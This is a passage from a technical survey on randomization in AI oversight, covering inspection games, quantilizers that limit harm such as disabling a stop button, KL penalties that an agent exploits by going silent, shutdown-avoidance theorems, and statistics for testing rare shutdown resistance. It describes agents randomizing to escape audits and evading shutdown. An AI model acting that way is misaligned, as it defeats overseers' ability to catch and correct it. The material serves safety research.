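Both deterministic policies earn 0, and a policy that flips a fair coin earns 5 on average. If we considered only deterministic agents in a safety argument, we would conclude that the overseer catches every attempt, but an agent that randomizes escapes half the time. Bell and colleagues use the same payoffs for Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death can predict where a man will flee to escape him.

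An ε-greedy learner can't settle on any policy in this problem, because the only ratifiable policy is the even split and the learner always favors one action. Instead, it keeps switching which action it favors. A softmax learner does better if its temperature falls slowly. In simulations of an uneven version, where the best policy picks one city with probability 2/3, slow cooling reliably led to that policy.

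Softmax learning can fail too. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even split, but learning pushes the agent away from that policy whenever the agent gets close to it. They prove that the softmax learner almost surely never settles. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores -10 and a win scores 1, simulated ε-greedy learners moved from one action to the next in ever longer cycles. The researchers believe, but haven't proved, that even the long-run share of each action doesn't converge. The results of evaluating such an agent would depend on when it was evaluated.

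Every environment in which rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but that policy may be neither optimal nor reachable by learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for simple problems of this kind. If an overseer assigns the rewards, the overseer's reasoning matters too. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximizes an overseer's score, and works out when the agent's behavior matches its own decision theory and when it matches the overseer's.

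The need for a randomized policy also depends on whether the overseer predicts the agent's probabilities or its actual choice. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor has a fixed accuracy about the action itself, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal. An overseer who knows the tampering agent's random seed, and not just its probabilities, can replay the draw and audit the right log every time.

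### Agents that predict each other

Two deterministic players can't always predict each other perfectly and act on their predictions. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs that read each other's code, predict the other's choice perfectly, and choose whatever wins against it. If the first chooses heads, the second chooses tails, but then the first would have predicted that and chosen tails. The same problem arises if the first chooses tails, so no pair of choices is consistent.

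Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, resolve this with an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program asks the oracle whether another program $M$, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above $p$. The oracle's answer follows three rules:

- If the probability is above $p$, it answers 1.
- If the probability is below $p$, it answers 0.
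- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that answers all such questions consistently.

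An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose between them. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{action }1)-u(\text{action }0)+1}{2},$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. The answer is 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better. The agent randomizes only if they tie, as the averaging argument would suggest. In matching pennies, if the second player chose heads more than half the time, the first would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, contradicting the assumption. The same happens below half, so the second player must choose heads exactly half the time, and by the same reasoning so must the first.

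In general, agents that consult the same reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. When an agent is indifferent between actions, its preferences don't favor any particular probabilities, so these come from the consistency requirement. This limits the advice to break ties in favor of safe behavior. In the inspection game without commitment, the agent is indifferent between complying and violating. If a designer made it always comply, the overseer would have no reason to inspect, and the pair would no longer be in equilibrium. That is good if the designer can guarantee compliance, but dangerous if the overseer stops inspecting and the guarantee is wrong.

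Later work extended the oracles to agents that learn about each other over time. This is difficult because the set of strategies the agents consider possible must include the best responses of agents who are unsure which strategies in that set the others are using. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructed such a set. It also showed that agents converge to an approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

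*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended that result. In a known game that repeats forever, ordinary Bayesian agents also converge to an approximate equilibrium, which may be mixed even though the agents aren't required to randomize. For unknown games, the result still relies on Thompson sampling. A program can approximate the strategies ever more closely but can't compute how close it is, so the result is a theoretical foundation, not a practical algorithm. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles, and a new variant of them, for agents that must also predict themselves.

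None of these theorems implies that an agent will obey. Agents with a reflective oracle would play the inspection game at its equilibrium, and so would violate the rule one time in ten.

### A test for oversight situations

To find out whether a given situation calls for randomization, a designer can ask these questions in order:

1. **Can the agent face the same decision twice in one run without knowing it?** If so, a stochastic policy may be strictly best. Adding memory may be better still, as the counter was for the monitoring program.
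2. **Does anyone respond to the agent's action probabilities?** If so, compare the values of whole policies, because comparing actions under the current policy can favor the wrong one. Check which policies are ratifiable before training a value-based learner.
3. **Do the parties have opposed interests and choose without seeing each other's move?** If so, write out the payoffs. If someone would rather move from every cell, any equilibrium involves randomizing. An overseer who can commit to random inspections may then be able to make the agent's best response deterministic.
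4. **Is the answer to all three no?** An agent that acts alone, or shares a payoff with its overseer, then has a deterministic policy that is as good as any. If it randomizes anyway, look for ties, exploration or a sampling temperature.

The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes. A coding agent might start each file with an empty context, while its developers set its permissions according to how often it obeyed in sampled tests. Giving the agent a log of its earlier decisions would solve the memory problem, but the developers would still be rewarding a policy, while a value-based learner would be comparing individual actions.

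## Limiting harm by sampling instead of maximizing

An agent that acts alone on a correct objective gains nothing by randomizing. But if the objective leaves out some kind of harm, an action that causes that harm may score highest, and then a maximizer will always choose it. An agent that samples from behavior people already trust can keep such actions rare.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. It takes a utility function and a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as the actions people would take in the agent's place. The quantilizer ranks the actions by utility and draws one at random from the best fraction $q$ of $D$. With $q=1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches a maximizer.

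In this example, people disable the stop button once in a million actions, and the utility function wrongly scores that action highest.

| Action | Utility | Base | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the stop button, then work | 12 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Work fast | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Work at the usual pace | 8 | 0.749999 | 0.49999 | 0 | 0 |
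| Do nothing | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average utility* | | 6.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 12 |

Each action above the cutoff gets its base probability divided by $q$. The action at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, which is no more than that, and the actions below it get none. So no action's probability $Q(a)$ exceeds $D(a)/q$. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm an action does, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

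Expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted behavior. With $q=0.01$, the agent disables the button at most once in 10,000 actions, whatever its utility function. The designer only needs to know that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause serious harm, not which actions are harmful.

A maximizer has no such limit. It makes its chosen action $1/D(a)$ times as likely as before, which is a factor of a million here and would be a billion if people disabled the button once in a billion actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that when actions form a continuum, each has base probability zero, so any rule that always picks one action can do unlimited harm. This includes rules that maximize a weighted sum of utility and similarity to human demonstrations.

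Among all policies that make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows. The averaging argument for deterministic policies doesn't apply because it compares policies under one known objective, while the designer wants protection against every harm function whose expected value is low under the base distribution. Spreading probability over many actions limits how much any one of them can add to the expected harm.

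The limit also helps with an old worry that agents that settle for good-enough plans may build a maximizer, since that may be a good-enough plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) notes that a quantilizer will rarely do this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution.

The requirement that $c$ is never negative matters because unmeasured benefits can hide unmeasured harm. Suppose the utility function misses a benefit of 1 in the lower-scoring 99% of trusted behavior and a harm of 99 in the top 1%. The two cancel, so the trusted behavior looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes a harm of 99 every time. Carey proves that if unmeasured benefits and harms are both unbounded, quantilizing has no guarantee. If only the harms are bounded, quantilizing has a guarantee, but either pure imitation or pure maximization has a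 better one.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with a deliberately flawed reward. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on the true score in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with $q=0.01$. There, the program averaged the predicted movements of each joint instead of sampling one. The average of two safe movements can be one that no demonstrator would make. Averaging also makes the policy deterministic, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

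Other kinds of randomness don't provide the same protection as quantilizing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a grid where good tiles are worth 0.9 and a faulty tile displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. It reports that Q-learning with random exploration and a softmax version both failed to overcome the faulty reward, while quantilizing helped. A softmax policy favors the highest-scoring actions, even those a trusted person would rarely take.

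### How the bound weakens over many steps

If a quantilizer draws a complete plan from the best fraction $q$ of trusted plans and then follows it, the limit of $1/q$ applies to the whole run. If it quantilizes again at each step, the factors multiply, so a sequence of $T$ actions can become $(1/q)^T$ times as likely.

Suppose disabling the stop button takes three particular actions in a row, and trusted people take each one independently with probability 1/100, so they disable the button in one run in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step with $q=0.01$ disables it in every run if each of the three actions scores highest at its step.

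Sampling whole plans avoids this but reduces performance. A plan from the best 1% of human plans for a long project will usually be far less impressive than one in which every decision is among the best 1%.

Step-by-step quantilizing is less of a problem if a single action does the harm and earlier choices don't affect how often trusted people take it. If they disable the button once in a million steps, they do so in about 0.1% of 1,000-step runs. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does so in at most 9.5% of runs, which is less than 100 times as often. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to many-step problems by assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Without such an assumption, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper.

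### Penalties for departing from a base model

A language model can serve as the base distribution. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling $N$ actions and taking the best, which it describes as simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. The probability that a given action appears among the $N$ samples is at most $N\,D(a)$, so choosing the best of 100 puts the same limit on an action's probability as quantilizing with $q=0.01$.

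Developers more often use the penalty described earlier for departing from a base model $\pi_0$, which is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) explains that maximizing reward alone makes a language model's output distribution collapse. With a KL penalty, training approximates a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

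KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas a quantilizer limits the ratio for every action. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has a KL divergence of at most $\ln 100\approx4.6$. But a policy with a KL divergence of 4.6 can take a one-in-a-million action with any probability $p$ that satisfies

$$p\ln\frac{p}{10^{-6}}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}}\le4.6,$$

which allows $p$ to reach about 38%. The quantilizer's limit is 0.01%.

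The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each action's base probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. If rewards span a finite range of width $w$, no action becomes more than $e^{w/\beta}$ times as likely as under the base policy. This limit is about 100 when $w/\beta=4.6$, but about 485 million when $w/\beta=20$, which gives no protection against an action with a base probability of one in a million.

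### When the base model is a learned predictor

All these limits compare the agent with its base model. If that model only predicts what trusted people would do, the agent can inherit its errors. Suppose people never disable the stop button, but the model assigns that action a probability of 1%. The model still predicts well, since the KL divergence from the people's behavior to the model's is only 0.01. An agent that copies the model incurs no penalty, yet it disables the button in 1% of cases, and the KL divergence from its behavior to the people's is infinite. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could disable the button every time.

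Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this problem is worst in new situations. Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. Now add a clause saying that once some event $E$ happens, they switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
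2. If describing $E$ and that policy takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the new hypothesis starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
3. Until $E$ happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When $E$ happens, the predictor therefore still gives the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent can switch to this behavior at a total KL cost of about $\Delta$ bits.

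If $\Delta$ is 20, the penalty is about 14 in the units used above. The agent incurs it only once, so over a million tokens it is negligible per token. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extremely slowly.

The KL penalty still has an advantage over some alternatives. Under any finite KL limit, an action that the base policy gives zero probability stays at zero. Cohen and colleagues show that if the limit is on total variation distance (the total difference between the probabilities) instead, the agent adds probability only to actions that maximize its flawed objective, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

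Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B as both the base model and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Its total KL budget was 10 or 20 per 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned 0.5. Switching to silence used most of the budget, and staying silent then used little more. With a budget of 10, the agent managed this only part of the time.

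A KL budget of 10 lets an agent adopt behavior found in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are repeatedly silent even that often, so the agent was probably exploiting the base model's uncertainty about people. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained base model above the budget-10 agents 85% of the time and above the budget-20 agents 89% of the time. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. A low KL divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent is close to its base model.

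The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple behavior its base model hasn't ruled out while diverging little from that model. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple, as the theorem requires. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy can stay within the divergence limit, not that training will find it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic.

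They propose a more cautious base model that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The cautious model uses 0.4 and 0.3, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, the model never overestimates how likely they are to take an action. A KL limit relative to this model is then at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. For the same reason, the quantilizer's bound holds again if the agent keeps each action's probability below $1/q$ times the cautious value and asks for help otherwise. But nobody has a practical way to compute this model for a large system.

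Later work has applied caution to the reward instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty made a language model much worse when it was trained with an ordinary learned reward, but better when it was trained with a pessimistic reward model. The resulting policy was far from its base model. The comparison used win rates, which would barely change if a policy took a disastrous action very rarely.

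### Why randomness alone doesn't prevent shutdown avoidance

Quantilizing keeps the stop button working only if actions sampled from the base distribution rarely disable it. Without a trusted base distribution, an agent that randomizes may be as likely to avoid shutdown as one that maximizes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves results of this kind for many decision rules, extending an earlier theorem that optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open and avoid shutdown.

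The central concept is retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of ending up in each set of outcomes. Let $A$ contain only shutdown and $B$ contain the outcomes available to an agent that keeps running. The rule is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if some fixed rearrangement of $\theta$ turns every parameter that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$. If $n$ rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, then among all rearrangements of any $\theta$, at least $n$ times as many favor $B$ as favor $A$.

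Suppose the agent can shut down, do task 1 or do task 2, and these options have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six orders, and shutdown has each utility in two of them. The table shows how often three rules choose shutdown.

| Utility of shutdown | Maximizer | Softmax, temperature 1 | Random choice among utilities of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |
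| 0 | 0% | 0.005% | 0% |
| *Average* | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Under all three rules, the agent keeps running two-thirds of the time on average, the same as if it ignored utility and chose uniformly at random. The average is the same for any rule that depends only on the utilities, because each outcome has each utility equally often. With nine tasks instead of two, the agent would keep running 90% of the time.

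Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers softmax policies, random choice among optimal or good-enough options, taking the best of $k$ options drawn uniformly at random, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. It doesn't cover a rule that always shuts down, or a quantilizer with a non-uniform base distribution, since rearranging the utilities leaves that distribution unchanged.

Suppose trusted people shut down 98% of the time and do each of two tasks 1% of the time. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ keeps running at most 4% of the time, whatever the utilities. With $q=0.01$, the limit is 200%, so it has no effect, and the agent keeps running in four of the six orders, as the maximizer does.

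*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the theorem to a trained agent that faces a shutdown choice in an unfamiliar situation. Training rules out some goals but doesn't constrain how the agent values states it never saw. If the agent could keep returning to any of $n$ new states, then at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. The result assumes that the agent acts optimally for a goal drawn at random from those that fit, cares enough about the distant future, and can't get back to any state it saw in training. Real training is unlikely to pick goals uniformly, so the fraction doesn't predict how likely a real agent is to avoid shutdown.

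In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to this style of counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can't leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the count implies that most agents will choose to enter it. If a sophisticated agent would value all these states alike, as one might reply, then we can't learn much about ordinary shutdown by counting states either. In the example above, splitting shutdown into three differently valued states would raise its average share from 1/3 to 3/5. Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

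These objections affect the prediction that agents will avoid shutdown, but they don't make randomness a remedy, because a softmax policy with the wrong values still usually acts on those values.

### Learning against an adversary

Randomness has a clearer benefit when someone can predict a learner's choices and exploit them. Suppose an overseer can audit one of two logs each day, and an attacker tampers with one of them. If the attacker knows the overseer's deterministic rule, the attacker always tampers with the log that won't be audited. After 10,000 days, the overseer has missed all 10,000 attacks, but would have missed at most 5,000 of them by always auditing the log that was tampered with more often.

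This difference, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight, is called *regret* in learning theory. The same argument applies to any deterministic learner, so such a learner's regret can grow in proportion to time.

A randomized learner can do much better than a deterministic one if the adversary knows its probabilities but not its next draw. In a standard method, the learner picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the action's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a small constant. This is a softmax policy applied to past losses.

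To bound the regret, suppose there are $N$ actions, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the learner sees every action's loss after each round. Add up the weights $e^{-\eta L}$ and follow the logarithm of the sum, which starts at $\ln N$. In each round it falls by at least $\eta$ times the learner's expected loss, minus $\eta^2/8$. After $T$ rounds it is still at least $-\eta L_{\text{best}}$, because the best action's weight is part of the sum. Rearranging gives

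$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}=\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}\quad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}.$$

For the two logs over 10,000 days, the bound is about 59, compared with at least 5,000 for the deterministic overseer. Choosing one log at random on the first day and auditing it every day wouldn't work, because the attacker would soon see which log it was.

The method can have low regret and still be unsafe, because it gives every action a positive probability and relies on the learner being able to recover from a bad choice.

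### Delegating risky steps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies environments with traps, which are states that permanently reduce what the agent can earn. In one of two possible environments, action $a$ earns 1 per step and action $b$ leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't reliably avoid the trap, and if it chooses at random, it still falls in half the time.

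Kosoy therefore lets the agent hand individual steps to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take a best long-term action with probability above some $\epsilon$ in every state. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
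2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking that action. If so, it acts, and if not, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

Regret and the number of delegations to the advisor both become small relative to the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. When the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret per step falls by a factor of 10, and the number of delegations grows by about a factor of 10. But the bounds are loose. With 100 hypotheses, the number of hypotheses alone multiplies the regret bound by 1,000. If the unspecified constant is 1, the horizon must exceed a trillion steps before the bound rules out any possible level of average regret.

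The protection against traps doesn't depend on the agent's random draw. As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the check blocks every action the advisor would never take. If the advisor never disables the stop button, the agent won't either, even if its reward doesn't depend on the button. The remaining risk is that the agent discards the true hypothesis, and a lower threshold makes this less likely.

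Kosoy's proof of the regret bound uses the random draw, which makes the algorithm simple to state and analyze. But the theorem bounds average regret over the hypotheses, so by the averaging argument some deterministic way of choosing hypotheses does at least as well.

The advisor can also be deterministic, but must then always take a best action. An advisor who randomizes can qualify while knowing much less. If there are ten actions and all are safe, an advisor who picks uniformly at random meets Kosoy's condition for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1, and the agent learns which actions are best. But the advisor must have zero probability of taking a trap. If disabling the stop button is a trap, an advisor who does it once in a million actions fails the condition, although a quantilizer could use the same person's behavior as its base distribution.

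## Testing a language model that is sampled

A definition of corrigibility may require that an agent never refuse a stop request, or that it refuse at most one in a million. Testing a language model against either requirement involves knowing how software samples text from the model, because how often it refuses depends partly on settings outside the model.

### How decoding settings change the support

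At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses the softmax rule to turn these scores into probabilities. The model is therefore a softmax policy whose actions are tokens. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0, the software takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

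Softmax probabilities are never zero, so sampling at any positive temperature can produce any finite text, including any refusal. Many systems therefore add a cut-off. The common "top-p" rule keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those of the tokens it kept. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that this can remove tokens with probabilities of up to $1-p$. After the words "My name", for example, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 rules out even "was".

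Suppose a model answers a stop request with one token. At temperature 1, it gives "stop" a probability of 96%, "continue" 3% and "ask" 1%.

| Decoding settings | Probability of "continue" |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 3% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.98 | 3% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | 0.1% |
| Temperature 2 first, then top-p 0.95 | 13.8% |
| Top-p 0.95 first, then temperature 2 | 0 |

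The logits are the same in every row, but "continue" is in the support in only some of them. The last two rows differ only in the order of the two operations. Aboulalaâ applies the temperature first, while *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) chooses the tokens to keep from the model's own probabilities and then applies the temperature. The policy under test is therefore the model together with its decoding software. Changing only the software can change whether the policy meets any definition that refers to actions with positive probability, such as Hudson's equal sets.

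A top-p cut-off is not a safety mechanism, because it removes improbable tokens whether or not they are safe. If "continue" had a probability of 96%, top-p at 0.95 would remove "stop". The cut-off also applies to one token at a time, so it can keep every token of a very improbable sequence. A refusal of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a total probability of about one in a million, but top-p at 0.95 removes none of its tokens.

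### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic in practice

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet deployed models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding differences that arise when batch size changes. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control.

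The lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with the batch-invariant routines instead of 26.

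Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the output only when the top two scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. As with the near ties in earlier sections, a model that scores stopping and continuing almost equally may do either, depending on who else is using the server. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the errors hardly affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but do affect those between 0.2 and 0.8, and that they also influence the text at temperatures above 0. A few spot checks can miss the effect. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B in batches of different sizes, the output changed in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128.

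In a causal model, the batch is another random input to the agent's decision rule. Requests in the same batch share this input, so runs that a tester sends at the same moment may not be independent. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes fixing the random seed, which controls the sampling, from using batch-invariant software, which controls the rounding. The fixed-noise counterfactuals described earlier need both, because they require replaying a run exactly.

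### Measuring a refusal rate

A tester must first decide what counts as one trial. A model might write "I'll stop after this test" and then run ten more commands. The probability of its first token is weak evidence of whether it will stop. Its next action is better evidence, but only the whole run shows whether it stopped. Formal obedience concerns whether the agent shuts down, so the whole run is the natural unit. *ShutdownMod* scores the model's next response, or the one after it if the model first checks who sent the request. Because it blocks any further work, it can't distinguish a model that would have stopped two steps later from one that would never have stopped.

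The tester fixes and records the model version, temperature, cut-offs, reasoning effort and serving software. This is difficult with commercial models. *ShutdownMod* requested a temperature of 1 for its two benchmarks, but notes that the providers may not have applied identical settings.

The last step is to repeat the test and report a rate with an interval. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

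$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Three failures in 1,000 runs give a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.87%.

These figures assume independent runs, but repeated tests on one task are rarely independent. Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, never resisted in *ShutdownMod*'s 3,000 tests on a set of command-line tasks. If the tests were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be 0.1%. But there were only 50 tasks, so the model could resist every time on 5.8% of all such tasks and still have a 5% chance of never resisting in the tests. *ShutdownMod* calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks, which accounts for this dependence but gives an interval of zero when no failures occur. According to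 its appendix, such an interval doesn't establish zero risk.

Judging a model by a single answer per prompt can also be badly misleading. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts with five random seeds. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes came from the AI judge that classified the answers. For one model at temperature 0, the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes.

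### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Direct testing needs about $1/p$ runs for each failure it finds. Other methods extract more information from each run, or extrapolate.

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a bad behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability $p$ of producing the behavior and convert it into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is roughly linear in $\psi$. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

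In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\log p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase gives a predicted failure probability of 0.56% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

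Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecast probability for the worst prompt was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model would seek power, preserve itself or copy itself elsewhere. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the smaller test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. The forecasts extended at most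 three orders of magnitude beyond the test data and assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

Angell and colleagues estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from this altered model $q$, and weight each answer $x$ by how much less likely it was under the original model $p$:

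$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}(x\text{ is a failure})\Big].$$

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 runs and the altered model fails in half of its runs. In 500 runs, the altered model fails about 250 times. These failures have an average weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate of the original model's failure rate is $250/5{,}000/500=0.0001$. Running the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no failures. In tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

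The estimate leaves out any kind of failure that the original model can produce but the altered model can't. Angell and colleagues therefore mix some of the original model's probabilities into the altered one. A kind of failure that remains very unlikely under the mixture can still be missing from a small sample, which makes the estimate too low. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. An agent's run involves many more tokens, so its importance weights are likely to vary much more.

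Their estimates also show that testing one prompt tells us little about how a model will answer another, even a rewording of it. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes with an estimated probability of about one in a million. For one of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%.

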